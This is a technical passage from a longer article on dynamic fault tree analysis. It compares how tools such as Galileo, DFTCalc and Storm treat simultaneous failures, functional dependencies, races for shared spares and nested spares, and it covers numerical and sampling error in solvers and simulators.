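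The nets are small enough to be practical. The number of places and transitions grows in proportion to the size of the tree, and the HECS tree with 107 nodes becomes a net with 273 places and 303 transitions. Each of the three reported translations took less than a second. The experiments don't test whether Galileo, DFTCalc and Storm follow the rules that the paper assigns to them, and the framework leaves out repairs.

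Storm has included the translation since version 1.2.1. Storm's *GSPN semantics for DFTs* gives the command for exporting the net to GreatSPN, a graphical Petri net editor where an engineer can inspect it. The example command has no option for choosing between the rule sets.

### When a gate triggers a dependency

So far the trigger has been a single component. In real systems it is often a subsystem, such as a complete power supply, which the tree represents as a gate. A failure must move up the tree to that gate before the FDEP carries it back down to a component. That component may be an input of another gate that the program has already evaluated.

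In an example from Junges and colleagues, B's failure causes gate S to fail, S triggers component C, and a PAND takes both B and C as inputs. They consider it natural to treat B and C as failing together, so that an inclusive PAND fails. Their new rules produce this result by processing S and the dependency before the PAND. AND and OR gates don't need such a strict order, because their failure doesn't depend on which input fails first. The example requires an extension of the new rules, because the basic version doesn't allow gates as triggers (hence the "no" in the earlier table of features).

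DFTCalc and Storm both accept gates as triggers, but their rules treat simultaneous failures differently. A tree with a gate as a trigger can therefore run without an error message in both programs and still have a different meaning in each.

Some trees with such dependencies have no consistent meaning. Suppose Z is an exclusive priority-OR gate, which fails only if A fails strictly before B, and Z's failure triggers B. When A fails, Z fails because B is still working, and Z's failure makes B fail at the same moment. But if A and B fail at the same moment, A didn't fail strictly before B, so Z shouldn't have failed. If Z didn't fail, nothing triggered B, so A did fail strictly first and Z should have failed.

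In the Petri net, this paradox makes the priorities impossible to assign. The net must process B before Z because B is an input of Z. It must also process Z no later than the dependency, and the dependency no later than B, so B would have to come before itself. Junges and colleagues propose rejecting such trees as ill-formed, which seems right, since any number a program returned would only reflect the order in which it happened to process the tree. With the rates used above, that number could be 0.0752 or 0. An inclusive priority-OR avoids the paradox because it also fails when A and B fail together. Storm analyses only inclusive priority-ORs, so it can't solve the paradoxical version.

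In the same part of the paper, Junges and colleagues agree with how the formal definition of Galileo's rules, published by Coppit, Sullivan and Dugan in 2000, treats simultaneous failures. But they found that an earlier algorithm by Manian, Coppit, Sullivan and Dugan, which is supposed to match this definition, gives different results for the trees discussed here. They don't report the size of the differences. Although the finding doesn't directly concern the FDEP version of the PC, where the trigger is a component, it is a good reason to treat 0.3935 as the value Galileo's rules imply and not as the program's actual output, which nobody can check without a working copy of Galileo.

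### Simplifying a tree can change the answer

Some programs simplify a tree before they solve it, and the order of propagation determines whether they can do this without changing the result. In an example from Junges's 2015 thesis, the two inputs of a PAND are the OR gates X and Y. Each OR gate has as inputs A and a component that can never fail. X and Y therefore fail exactly when A does, and both look redundant.

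Suppose that no two failures happen at the same time, and that each gate fails a moment after the failure that caused it. If we remove X and connect A directly to the left side of the PAND, A fails before Y and the PAND fails. If we instead remove Y and connect A to the right side, A fails before X and the PAND never fails. With a rate of 0.1 for A, the unreliability at time 1 is 0.0952 for the tree without X and 0 for the tree without Y. The original tree could give either value, depending on whether X or Y fails first.

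The problem disappears under bottom-up propagation. All three trees then give 0.0952 with an inclusive PAND and 0 with an exclusive one. Junges concludes that it is more natural to let gates fail at the same instant as the inputs that cause their failure. An engineer comparing two tools should give both the original file, because if one gets a simplified tree, the simplification may account for the difference in results.

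Other rewrites are wrong under all of the rules. A PAND over A and "B or C" is not equivalent to "A before B, or A before C", and Junges describes treating them as equivalent as a common mistake. If the components fail in the order B, A, C, the original gate can't fail, because "B or C" failed before A did, but the rewritten tree does fail, because A failed before C. With a failure rate of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for each of B and C, the probability of failure by time 1 is 0.0256 for the original tree and 0.0305 for the rewritten one. No two inputs of any PAND here fail at the same moment, so this error doesn't depend on how a tool treats simultaneous failures.

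Katoen's lecture describes a catalogue of 29 rules for simplifying dynamic fault trees. Researchers have proved 22 of them correct using HOL4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The work took about 80 hours and 1,500 lines of code. The proofs don't cover spare gates or FDEPs, so they don't show whether simplifications that involve dependencies are correct.

### Attempts at a single definition

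Several researchers have tried to define dynamic fault trees in a way that avoids the question of propagation order. *Towards a Sound Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (Rauzy, 2015) translates each gate into a small state machine with conditional transitions. After every event, the model instantly recalculates all the outputs until they stop changing, and a PAND responds only to the final values. In the OR version of the PC, X and B therefore fail together, with no intermediate stage in which only one has failed.

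A definition still has to specify whether a PAND fails when its inputs fail simultaneously. Rauzy's standard PAND doesn't, which gives 0.0175 for the OR version. But Rauzy considers the opposite choice equally acceptable and recommends a library with several kinds of PAND, so that the analyst can pick the one that suits the system. This is sensible, but it means that a file that labels a gate only as `pand` has no single correct number, even when each kind of PAND is precisely defined.

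Rauzy removes FDEPs before the analysis by replacing each dependent component, wherever it feeds a gate, with an OR gate over the component and its trigger. This turns the FDEP version of the PC into exactly the OR version, so the two must have the same unreliability. Galileo's rules give 0.3935 for both versions and DFTCalc's give 0.0175 for both, but Storm's give different values for the two.

The algebraic approaches reach the same equivalence by calculating with failure times. In *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018), an AND gate fails at the latest of its inputs' failure times and an OR gate at the earliest. A component with a trigger fails at its own failure time or the trigger's, whichever is earlier. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that this behavior is the same as an OR gate's.

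Failure times give a short derivation of the two lecture figures. If A fails at time a and B at time b, then X fails at min(a, b). An inclusive PAND needs min(a, b) ≤ b, which is always true, so Z fails whenever B does and the answer is 0.3935. An exclusive PAND needs min(a, b) < b, which is true only if a < b, so the answer is 0.0175. Neither result depends on the order in which a program evaluates the gates. *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model Checking* (2017) has separate operators for "before", "simultaneous" and "inclusive before", so an analyst using its algebra has to state which one applies.

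The proof about FDEPs assumes that a dependent component fails at the same instant as its trigger. Storm's rules in effect place the dependent failure a moment later, so the proof doesn't show that Storm is wrong. Which assumption fits a system depends on whether the trigger physically takes effect soon enough to matter. For the PC, that means whether the loss of mains power disables the switch before the switch can move.

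Rauzy also discusses a PAND whose two inputs depend on the same trigger. The result depends on which input fails first, and Rauzy thinks that such a model is probably incorrect. However, it isn't obvious that the problem arises under Rauzy's own definition. Once OR gates replace the FDEPs, both inputs fail in the same update, and the standard PAND doesn't fail. It may still be sensible to reject the model, since an engineer who draws it probably hasn't thought about what should happen.

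These definitions also have practical limits. Junges and colleagues observe that methods that avoid building a state space often handle only restricted classes of trees. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation into the State Space* (2015) also tries to avoid one, by working directly with sequences of events. Repairs are particularly difficult to handle because they allow a component to fail many times. Rauzy gives the example of a component that fails every 1,000 hours on average and is back in service almost immediately. Over 10,000 hours, a history with three failures is much more likely than one with a single failure, so a method that keeps only the shortest sequences would discard most of the probability. *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) covers repairs. Its definition leaves some choices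 of order open, but they don't affect the probabilities.

None of these proposals has become the standard. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) still describes dynamic fault trees as having dialects that differ subtly in meaning. The paper presents software that connects fault trees to attack trees with PAND gates and writes the result in Galileo format because many tools can read it. One of its examples is a drone crashing into a person. If an attack step and a component failure can happen at the same time in such a tree, the calculated probability of a crash may depend on which tool reads the file.

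### Storm's rules since 2018

The description of Storm's rules above comes from a 2018 paper, and Storm has had many releases since. The PAND appears to be unchanged. According to the documentation, it is still inclusive by default, and the analysis supports only inclusive gates. Propagation was probably still bottom-up in 2023, because Katoen's figure of 0.3935 is what bottom-up propagation with an inclusive PAND should give.

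There is no comparable evidence for FDEPs. Storm's documentation explains how to write a dependency but not when the program forwards the failure, and the lecture's example doesn't contain one. The claim that Storm forwards dependencies last therefore rests on the 2018 paper. Anyone with a copy of Storm can test it by running the FDEP version of the PC:

```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "A" "B";
"D" fdep "B" "A";
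"A" lambda=0.1 dorm=1.0;
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=1.0;
```

With a dormancy factor of 1, both components have their full failure rates from the start, so the result can't depend on how the program activates them. Storm's option `--timebound 1` sets the mission time to 1. A result of 0.0175 would confirm that Storm still evaluates gates before dependencies, and 0.3935 would mean that the rule has changed.

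## Competition for spares and answers that are ranges

An FDEP can make two components fail at the same moment when there is only one spare to replace them. Only one gate can have the spare, and a Galileo file has no entry for specifying which. Depending on the program, the result may be a probability that treats each gate as equally likely to get the spare, a range from the lowest to the highest value, or a single number that depends on the order in which the program processes the gates.

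### Claiming and activation

Replacing a component takes two steps. The spare gate claims the next free spare, and activation then raises that spare's failure rate from its dormant value to its full one. Under the rules that Junges and colleagues describe, claims are permanent, so a gate keeps a working spare even if the rest of its subsystem has failed.

If the spare is a whole subsystem, activation spreads to everything below it until it reaches another spare gate, which activates only the input it is using. FDEPs don't pass on activation.

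These rules don't suit every kind of backup. Junges discusses a system that needs two radios, which have separate power supplies and a standby generator strong enough to run both. Suppose the supplies and the generator each fail at a rate of 0.2 per year in use, and the generator can't fail before it starts. Once either supply has failed, the system depends only on the generator, and the system's unreliability at one year is 0.033. If the engineer draws the generator as a shared spare, the first radio to lose its supply claims the generator, the other radio can't use it, and the calculated unreliability is 0.062.

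Junges also considers a tree in which each radio claims its own connection to the generator, and both connections fail when the generator does. This puts the generator outside the spare gates, so no claim activates it. The result is 0.060 if the program gives the generator its full failure rate from the start, and 0 if the program leaves it dormant. A workaround gives the correct result of 0.033 by having the first radio that loses its supply claim the generator, and the other claim a connection that fails when the generator does.

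### A race for one battery

Junges and colleagues use the term "spare race" for two gates that need the same spare at the same moment. Their example is a small tree that could describe a machine with an overheating alarm and a cooling fan. The alarm runs on battery A, the fan runs on battery B, and battery C is a cold spare for both. X is a short circuit that destroys A and B together. If the alarm dies first and the fan later, the machine overheats without warning. If the fan dies while the alarm still works, an operator switches the machine off in time. The top event is therefore a PAND with the alarm's spare gate, S1, on the left and the fan's, S2, on the right:

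```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "S1" "S2";
"S1" csp "A" "C";
"S2" csp "B" "C";
"D" fdep "X" "A" "B";
"X" lambda=1.0 dorm=1.0;
"A" lambda=1.0e-12 dorm=1.0;
"B" lambda=1.0e-12 dorm=1.0;
"C" lambda=1.0 dorm=0.0;
```

X and C each have a rate of 1 per year when in use. A and B practically never fail on their own. (Their rates are tiny and not zero because some programs might reject a rate of zero.)

Suppose the fan always gets the spare battery. The alarm then dies when the short circuit happens, and the fan dies when C does, so the PAND's inputs fail from left to right. If the short circuit happens at time s, C has 1 − s years left in which to fail, so the probability that the machine overheats within a year is

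∫₀¹ e^(−s) · (1 − e^(−(1−s))) ds = (1 − 1/e) − 1/e = 1 − 2/e = 0.264

If the alarm always gets the battery, the fan fails first, the PAND becomes fail-safe, and the answer is 0. If a fair coin decides which one gets it, the answer is the average, 0.132. The two gates fail at different times in either case, so it makes no difference whether the PAND is inclusive or exclusive. The gap widens with the mission time. After five years, the answer is still 0 if the alarm always gets the battery, but 0.96 if the fan always does.

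### Drawing lots

Early researchers didn't intend dynamic fault trees to contain open choices. Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga explain in *A Compositional Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* that every tree had to become a Markov chain, which can't represent a choice without probabilities. Researchers therefore replaced each open choice with a fixed or a random one. According to Junges, the formal definition of Galileo's rules gives every outcome of a race the same chance. It assumes that the spares have equal properties but doesn't enforce this. Enforcing it wouldn't help with the machine, which has only one spare, because the difference is between the gates that compete for it.

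A coin toss also treats ignorance as chance. Suppose a factory has ten of these machines, each with its own batteries and its own risk of a short circuit. An independent coin toss for each machine gives a probability of 0.76 that at least one overheats within a year. But if all ten have the same wiring, the same side may win every time, and the engineer doesn't know which. The probability is then either 0 or 0.95, and an engineer who considers the two equally likely should estimate 0.48.

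"Equal chances" also needs a definition. In the Petri net of Junges and colleagues, random choice gives every enabled transition the same chance, which does not always give every gate the same chance. Suppose the alarm's gate has another spare ahead of C in its list that has already failed. The alarm's part of the net must register the failure of A, pass over the failed spare and claim C, which takes three steps. The fan's part needs only two. If the next step is always equally likely to belong to either gate, the fan gets C with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 3/16, or 11/16.

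### Leaving the choice open

DFTCalc and Storm use models that can contain a choice without probabilities. Storm uses a Markov automaton, which has the random delays of a Markov chain, except that in some states it moves immediately and may have several moves to choose from. In the method Volk and colleagues describe, each FDEP has a single dependent component, so the machine has one FDEP from X to A and another from X to B. After the short circuit, the automaton can forward the failure to A first, in which case S1 claims C before B fails, or to B first, in which case S2 claims C.

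A strategy is a complete set of instructions for making such choices. The program looks for the strategies with the lowest and highest failure probabilities, which for the machine are 0 and 0.264, up to numerical error. In a tree with several races, the strategy at either end of the range may combine outcomes that no single operating procedure would produce.

DFTCalc's interactive Markov chains also combine random delays with immediate moves, but only in a Markov automaton can an immediate move lead to several states with given probabilities. Storm needs this for dependencies that act only some of the time. In DFTCalc, the race arises from the signals that components send when they fail. Arnold and colleagues specify that a component can't delay its signal, so after the short circuit A and B both have a signal to send at the same instant, and the model doesn't fix which goes first. The range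 is again 0 to 0.264.

Even when the choice of which gate gets a spare is left open, causes must come before their effects. In an example from Junges, three gates share one spare. A failure destroys the primaries of the first two gates, and the second gate's failure would destroy the primary of the third. If everything happens in the same instant, the third gate can get the spare without contradiction. The second gate fails because the third has the spare, and the third needs the spare because the second has failed. Volk and colleagues avoid such loops by having dependent components fail immediately after their trigger instead of simultaneously with it. The first or second gate then has the spare before the third needs it.

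This rule covers only races that start with an FDEP. If A and B each had a fixed failure probability, both could have failed at time 0, and S1 and S2 would compete for C with no dependency to order them.

Some researchers reject open choices. Junges cites Merle and colleagues, who developed an algebra for dynamic fault trees, for the view that nondeterminism is hardly acceptable in engineering practice and that critical infrastructure should behave deterministically. Junges replies that people often operate these systems, and they may have imprecise instructions or fail to follow them. Engineers also analyse unfinished designs, before anyone has decided which component gets the spare. This seems right for the machine, whose designer can see from the range that giving the alarm first claim on the battery would remove the whole risk.

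### Fixing the order in the program

A program can also settle a race by processing the gates in a fixed order, such as their order in the file. It then returns a single number, either 0 or 0.264, with no sign that another order was possible. Reordering the file can reveal this, because the machine's tree means the same if the lines for S1 and S2 are swapped or if the FDEP lists B before A. If the answer changes from 0 to 0.264 after such an edit, the program has been fixing the order.

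When the order in which dependencies act makes no difference to the result, Storm deliberately explores only one order. It uses Volk and colleagues' method, which analyses the tree in advance to identify these dependencies. This saves a lot of work, but the result is correct only if the analysis never misses a case where the order matters.

### What the programs report

For the machine, Galileo's rules give 0.132. DFTCalc gives whichever end of the range the user selects. The web form pictured in Arnold and colleagues' paper is set to the minimum, which is 0 here. Volk and colleagues don't specify which end Storm reports by default, so it is safer to request both. The same goes for SAFEST, which runs Storm's code.

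If one program gives 0 and another gives 0.264 for the same tree, the numbers could be the two ends of the same range, so the difference does not necessarily indicate a bug. A minimum is only comparable with another minimum. It is also the optimistic end of the range, so a safety case that uses it needs evidence that the real system resolves its races in the favourable way.

A simulator follows one history at a time, so it has to pick a winner in each race. DFTRES needs an additional rule for this because the model it gets from DFTCalc leaves the choice open. With a fair coin as the rule and 10,000 ordinary runs, a simulator would report roughly 0.132 ± 0.007 for the machine. This interval excludes both 0 and 0.264 because it covers only sampling error, not uncertainty about the rule. To find the range, the user would have to simulate once with the alarm always winning and once with the fan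 always winning. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of races.

### Choices that don't matter

Many races have no effect on the top event. If the machine's top event were an AND gate over S1 and S2, the machine would fail when C does, whichever gate had claimed C, and the answer would be 0.264. With an OR gate, the machine would fail immediately because the gate without the spare would fail, and the answer would be 0.632, the probability of a short circuit within the year. Arnold and colleagues report that usually no nondeterminism remains after DFTCalc has combined and simplified its models.

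A race for a shared spare can change a subtree's unreliability without changing the probability of the top event. With the AND gate, the unreliability of S1 alone is 0.264 if the alarm gets the battery and 0.632 if it doesn't. Two tools could therefore give the same result for the system but different results for its subtrees. When subtree results differ, it is worth checking for shared spares before concluding that one of the programs is wrong.

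Junges gives an example in which a small change makes a harmless race matter. Two radios each have an antenna and a power adaptor. Both adaptors depend on a common power supply, and the radios share one spare battery. If the system needs both radios, it fails as soon as the power supply does, because only one radio can get the battery.

If one radio is enough to keep contact and the antennas have different failure rates, the probability of losing contact depends on which radio gets the battery. Suppose the battery fails at a rate of 0.5 per year, the first antenna at 0.1 and the second at 1.0, and both antennas still work when the power supply fails. The probability of losing contact within the following year is 0.45 if the first radio gets the battery and 0.78 if the second does. With identical antennas, the probability is the same either way while both work, but if one has already broken,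 the battery may go to the radio that can't use it.

A second battery doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose both radios have the same list of spares: a good battery with a failure rate of 0.1, then a poor one with a rate of 1.0. If the first radio, which has the good antenna, gets the good battery, the probability of losing contact within a year is 0.16. If the second radio gets it, each radio has one good part and one poor part, and the probability is 0.45. Junges adds that even spares with identical designs can differ if they are whole subsystems, because parts of one may have failed in storage.

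### Spares inside spares

A spare can contain spare gates of its own. In another version of the example, Junges and colleagues make the second radio a backup for the first. Each radio's power unit has an adaptor and can switch to a battery that the two radios share. If the backup's adaptor fails before the backup is in use, there are two possible rules. Under early claiming, the backup claims the battery at once, and the main radio can no longer have it. Under late claiming, the backup claims nothing until the main radio fails and the backup takes over.

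Neither rule is always the safer assumption. The table gives the probability of losing both radios within a year, starting just after failures in the backup. The main adaptor and the battery each fail at a rate of 0.5 per year in use, and the battery can't fail before it is in use.

| Situation at the start | Early claiming | Late claiming |
|---|---|---|
| The backup's adaptor and then its antenna have failed; the main antenna never fails | 0.393 | 0.090 |
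| Only the backup's adaptor has failed; the main antenna fails at a rate of 1.0, and the backup's never does | 0.202 | 0.282 |

In the first row, early claiming reserves the battery for a radio that no longer works. In the second, late claiming lets the main radio take the battery. That radio's antenna then fails, while the backup has a good antenna but no power.

Late claiming also requires a rule for when the backup's power unit fails. Suppose the backup's adaptor fails, then the main adaptor, and then the battery. With early failing, the backup's power unit fails as soon as the main radio claims the battery, because it has nothing left to claim. With late failing, it fails only when the backup takes over and has no power source. The two power units therefore fail in opposite orders under the two rules, which can change the result if their failures affect a PAND elsewhere. Late claiming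 can also cause a race without an FDEP. If a backup has two power units whose adaptors both failed in storage, they compete for the battery as soon as the backup takes over.

According to Junges, DFTCalc uses late claiming with early failing. The 2018 comparison lists early claiming for Storm and no support for nested spares in Galileo. Under these rules, DFTCalc should give 0.282 and Storm 0.202 for the second row of the table. A tighter tolerance will not remove this difference.

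The first row is less certain for Storm. In the method Volk and colleagues describe, the program marks an element as "don't care" once everything above it has failed, and it stores claims only for spare gates that still work. If Storm follows this description literally, it would free the battery when the backup's antenna breaks and return 0.090 despite early claiming. Running the tree with and without this optimisation would show whether Storm frees the battery.

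According to Junges, the right rule depends on the system. Early claiming is accurate if a technician fits the battery into the backup as soon as its adaptor fails, while late claiming is accurate if an automatic switch connects the battery only when a radio needs it.

### The rules side by side

The table lists the five sets of rules that Junges and colleagues compared. The last row gives the unreliability at one year of the machine with the alarm and the fan, calculated from these rules.

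| Rule | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm | Older Petri net | New Petri net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Markov chain | interactive Markov chain | Markov automaton | Markov chain | Markov automaton |
| PAND | inclusive | exclusive | inclusive | exclusive | both kinds |
| Failures spread | bottom-up | in any order | bottom-up | in any order | bottom-up |
| FDEPs act | before gates | interleaved with gates | after gates | interleaved with gates | before gates |
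| Choices | random, equal chances | open everywhere | open for FDEPs | random, equal chances | open for PANDs and spare gates |
| Nested spares | not supported | late claiming | early claiming | not supported | early claiming |
| Alarm and fan | 0.132 | 0 to 0.264 | 0 to 0.264 | shared spares not supported | 0 to 0.264 |

The later sources for the entries on Storm's PAND and on how failures spread don't cover Storm's claiming rule. Katoen's 2023 lecture still lists spare races and nested spares among the semantic problems of dynamic fault trees.

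The entries also describe published rules, which can differ from what a program does. Junges noted in 2015 that DFTCalc had recently gained a priority-OR gate, but the 2018 comparison lists none for it. The older Petri net's PAND entry is also doubtful, because Junges's thesis describes the gate as inclusive in the text but lists it as exclusive in the summary table. Running the alarm-and-fan file in DFTCalc and Storm for both the minimum and the maximum would at least check the last row for those two tools.

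## Numerical and sampling error

Two programs that apply the same rules to the same tree can still return slightly different numbers, because a solver cuts off an infinite sum or leaves out some of the states, and a simulator samples only some of the possible histories. An engineer can work out the size of most of these errors in advance and compare it with the gap between two results.

### Absolute and relative bounds

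An absolute error bound of 0.0001 means the result is within 0.0001 of the true value, however small that value is, while a relative bound of 1% means it is within 1% of the true value. In HECS-1-1, the small tree solved by hand earlier, an absolute bound of 0.0001 is about 0.1% of the system's unreliability of 0.1064 and 14% of the processor part's 0.0007. It is 100 times the bus part's 0.000001, so a program could return 0 for the buses and still be within the bound.

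Katoen compared Storm, DFTCalc and DFTRES on 369 benchmarks with an error bound of 0.0001, but the slides don't specify whether the bound was absolute or relative. An absolute bound of that size would guarantee almost nothing for highly reliable systems. This is one reason the tool competition QComp checks relative errors. Its 2020 report, *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues), notes that the simulator in PRISM, a widely used general program for probabilistic models, offers only absolute bounds.

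### Uniformization

Storm and PRISM both compute the probability of failure within a mission time by uniformization. In a Markov chain, different states have different exit rates. Uniformization replaces them with a single random clock that ticks at a rate Λ, which must be at least as high as the fastest exit rate. At each tick the chain either moves, with probabilities given by its own rates divided by Λ, or stays where it is. The number of ticks by time t has a Poisson distribution, so the unreliability is

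U(t) = Σₖ e^(−Λt) · (Λt)^k / k! · uₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here uₖ is the probability that the system has failed within k ticks. The program computes it by multiplying the starting distribution k times by the matrix I + Q/Λ, where Q holds the chain's rates and I is the identity matrix.

The sum has infinitely many terms, so the program stops after some number of ticks N. Since no uₖ can exceed 1, the part it omits is at most the probability of more than N ticks:

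R = 1 − Σₖ e^(−Λt) · (Λt)^k / k!, for k = 0 to N

The true value therefore lies between the partial sum and the partial sum plus R.

The processor part of HECS-1-1 passes through three stages with rates of 0.00024, 0.0002 and 0.0001 per hour. With Λ = 0.00024 per hour and a mission of 1,000 hours, Λt is 0.24. The first failure always occurs at the first tick. Each later tick causes the second failure with probability 5/6 and, once that has occurred, the third with probability 5/12.

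| Ticks included | Partial sum | Bound on the omitted part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 0.000629 | 0.00011 |
| 4 | 0.000695 | 0.0000054 |
| 5 | 0.000699 | 0.0000002 |

The true value is 0.0006996. A program with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 would stop after four ticks, and its result would be only 0.6% too low, although the tolerance allows 14%. The same tolerance does more harm for the buses, where Λt is only 0.002. The program would stop after one tick, before both buses could have failed, and return exactly 0.

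A partial sum is always too low unless the program corrects for the missing terms. Missing terms probably explain the gap of 0.00000008 between the formula's value for the motorbike and the one in Storm's documentation. With Λ = 1.5, a sum that stopped after eleven ticks would be too low by 0.00000007, which is close to that gap.

Uniformization becomes slow when one rate is much higher than the others. Suppose that two redundant components each take ten hours to repair on average. The repair rate of 0.1 per hour then sets the clock's rate, and a 1,000-hour mission needs about 150 ticks for an error below 0.000001. A ten-year mission has about 8,800 ticks on average, so the probability of no ticks is about e^(−8,800). This is too small for an ordinary computer number, and a naive program would store it as 0 and return 0 for everything. Storm avoids this with a method by Fox and Glynn, which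 starts from the most likely number of ticks and rescales.

No program in the 2020 competition could compute such time-limited probabilities exactly. Mean time to failure can be computed exactly because it requires only fractions. For the motorbike it is 53/33, which a solver with exact arithmetic can return. An engineer who wants to compare two tools without numerical error can start with the mean time to failure, if both tools offer an exact mode.

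### Rounding

Most solvers use double-precision numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. That is usually enough, but a single subtraction can lose many of them. The hand formula for the processor part combines terms as large as 4.9 to get 0.0007, which is harmless. For a six-minute mission, the true value is 8 × 10^(−16), about the same as the spacing between neighbouring double-precision numbers near 6, so the formula would return rounding error. Uniformization avoids this problem because it adds only positive terms. A program that calculates reliability and subtracts it from 1 has the same problem as the formula, and it can't resolve any unreliability below about 10^(−16). The DFTRES paper by Budde and colleagues deals with values under 10^(−30).

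*Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) tests rounding with a small model whose probability of reaching a target is 1/2 + 10^(−18). The tools had to check whether this probability is at most 1/2, which is false. In double precision, the value rounds to 0.5, so Storm 1.6.4 returned "true", even with its option for guaranteed error bounds, and only its exact mode gave the correct result. PRISM and a third program, mcsta, also returned the wrong result in some settings.

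An error of 10^(−18) can't explain a visible gap between two unreliabilities, but it matters when a requirement falls exactly on the threshold, or when a calculation repeats the same small error many times. Hartmanns handles this by calculating a lower and an upper bound, always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the true value must lie between them. On processors that can set the rounding direction in each instruction, this took almost no extra time.

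### Iterations that stop too early

A far larger error can come from the rule for stopping an iterative method. Programs often use value iteration to find the probability that a system ever fails, or its mean time to failure. Each state starts with a rough value, and in every round the program recalculates it from the values of the states that can follow. The results approach the true values but may never reach them. For years, tools stopped when a round changed the values by less than some tolerance, but a small change does not guarantee that the remaining error is small.

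Suppose that each hour a machine breaks down permanently with probability 0.0000001, is retired with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. Breakdown and retirement are equally likely to come first, so the probability that the machine ever breaks down is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0000001 after one round. With an absolute tolerance of 0.000001, the program stops there. With a relative tolerance of 0.000001, which is PRISM's default, it stops after about 910,000 rounds and returns 0.083. In both cases the program gives no warning that its result is far from the correct value.

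Haddad and Monmege demonstrated the problem in 2014 and proposed interval iteration, which runs a second sequence that approaches the true value from above. The gap between the two sequences bounds the error, so the program can safely stop when the gap is small enough. This takes about 70 million rounds for the machine. Small models can also need many rounds, and one public benchmark with only 41 states needs seven million.

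Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) warns that the old rule can give results "significantly off" and that this affects practical benchmarks too. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that the old rule meets the requested error on most case studies. These claims are compatible, since a rule can work on most models and fail without warning on the rest. Both papers offer faster methods with guaranteed bounds. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), which deals with long-run probabilities such as availability, describes the older implementations as best-effort solutions without guarantees.

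The 2020 competition had a track for methods with guaranteed bounds, in which results had to be within a relative error of 10^(−6). The standard versions of mcsta, PRISM and Storm and a fourth program, PET, returned no incorrect results in this track. A second configuration of Storm, with fixed settings, returned one. In a stricter track, with an allowed relative error of 10^(−14), mcsta returned nine incorrect results and Storm three. mcsta's nine came from running value iteration until the stored numbers stopped changing, which rounding alone can cause well before they reach the true value.

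Even a sound method can contain mistakes. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues mention in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail, which causes problems on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards, the class of measures that includes mean time to failure, never finishes on some inputs. They developed a version of interval iteration for probabilities with a computer-checked proof that covers the mathematics, the code and the rounding. It runs about as fast as existing tools.

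For dynamic fault trees, the risk depends mainly on repairs. Without repairs, no component recovers, so the chain has no loops and value iteration converges in as many rounds as the longest path has steps. The risk is even lower when computing unreliability at a mission time, because uniformization has its own error bound. With repairs, the system can move back and forth between the same states millions of times before it fails, as the machine in the example does, so an engineer should insist on a method with guaranteed bounds.

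### Exploring part of the state space

When a tree has too many states to build, a program can build only some of them and solve the chain twice, once assuming the system never fails from an unexplored state and once assuming it fails there immediately. The true value lies between the two results. In an example from Katoen's lecture, a first pass gives an unreliability between 0.023 and 0.974, and exploring more states narrows the interval to between 0.145 and 0.535.

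Unlike a simulator's confidence interval, this interval is certain to contain the true value, apart from rounding error. But its midpoint is not necessarily a good estimate. In Katoen's example, the midpoint moves from 0.50 to 0.34, although the second interval lies entirely inside the first. A report that gave only the midpoints would therefore seem to show two conflicting results.

A program must explore deeply to bound the probability of a rare failure tightly. If a program explored the processor part of HECS-1-1 only as far as the second failure, the lower bound would be 0 and the upper bound would be 0.021, the probability of two failures within 1,000 hours. That upper bound is 30 times the true value. Programs that return only a lower bound can be much further off. In the 2023 competition, the program Ragtimer returned a correct lower bound of 2.8 × 10^(−18) for a chemical model whose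 true probability is 1.7 × 10^(−7), which is 60 billion times as large (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*).

### How many runs a simulator needs

A plain simulator generates n independent histories and counts the failures. If each history fails with probability p, the share of failures has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For large n the share is roughly normally distributed, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction. Relative to p, the half-width is

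1.96 · √((1 − p) / (n · p))

Estimating a failure probability p with a 95% confidence interval whose half-width is 10% of p takes n = 384 · (1 − p)/p runs, or about 384/p when p is small. The processor part, with p = 0.0007, needs about 550,000 runs, and the buses, with p = 0.000001, need 384 million. In both cases the runs include about 384 failures on average. A half-width of 1% takes 100 times as many runs.

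In the 2020 competition, modes, a simulator from the same toolset as mcsta, solved 27 problems when results had to be within 5% of the true value, but only 19 when they had to be within 0.1%. The tighter limit takes 2,500 times as many runs.

The normal formula is least reliable when failures are few. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares it with an exact interval based on the binomial distribution. The exact interval is somewhat too wide but always has at least the stated confidence level, while the normal one can fall short of it. For example, if a simulation produces 7 failures in 10,000 runs, the normal interval is 0.0002 to 0.0012 and the exact one is 0.0003 to 0.0014. If it produces no failures, the normal formula gives 0 to 0, as if the result were certain, while the exact method gives 0 to 0.00037.

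The normal formula is unreliable even when one failure is expected. A million runs for the buses would produce no failures 37% of the time, and the resulting interval, from 0 to 0, would miss the true value. Across all possible outcomes, the "95%" interval contains the true value only 63% of the time. Bai and Lam mention the natural practice of running a simulation until it has produced, say, 30 failures. The relative half-width is then about 36%, so two tools that each stopped at 30 failures could easily differ by a third.

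Other simulators make the uncertainty in their results easier to see. In *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees*, plain simulation of highly reliable systems sometimes returned the interval from 0 to 1, which excludes no possible probability.

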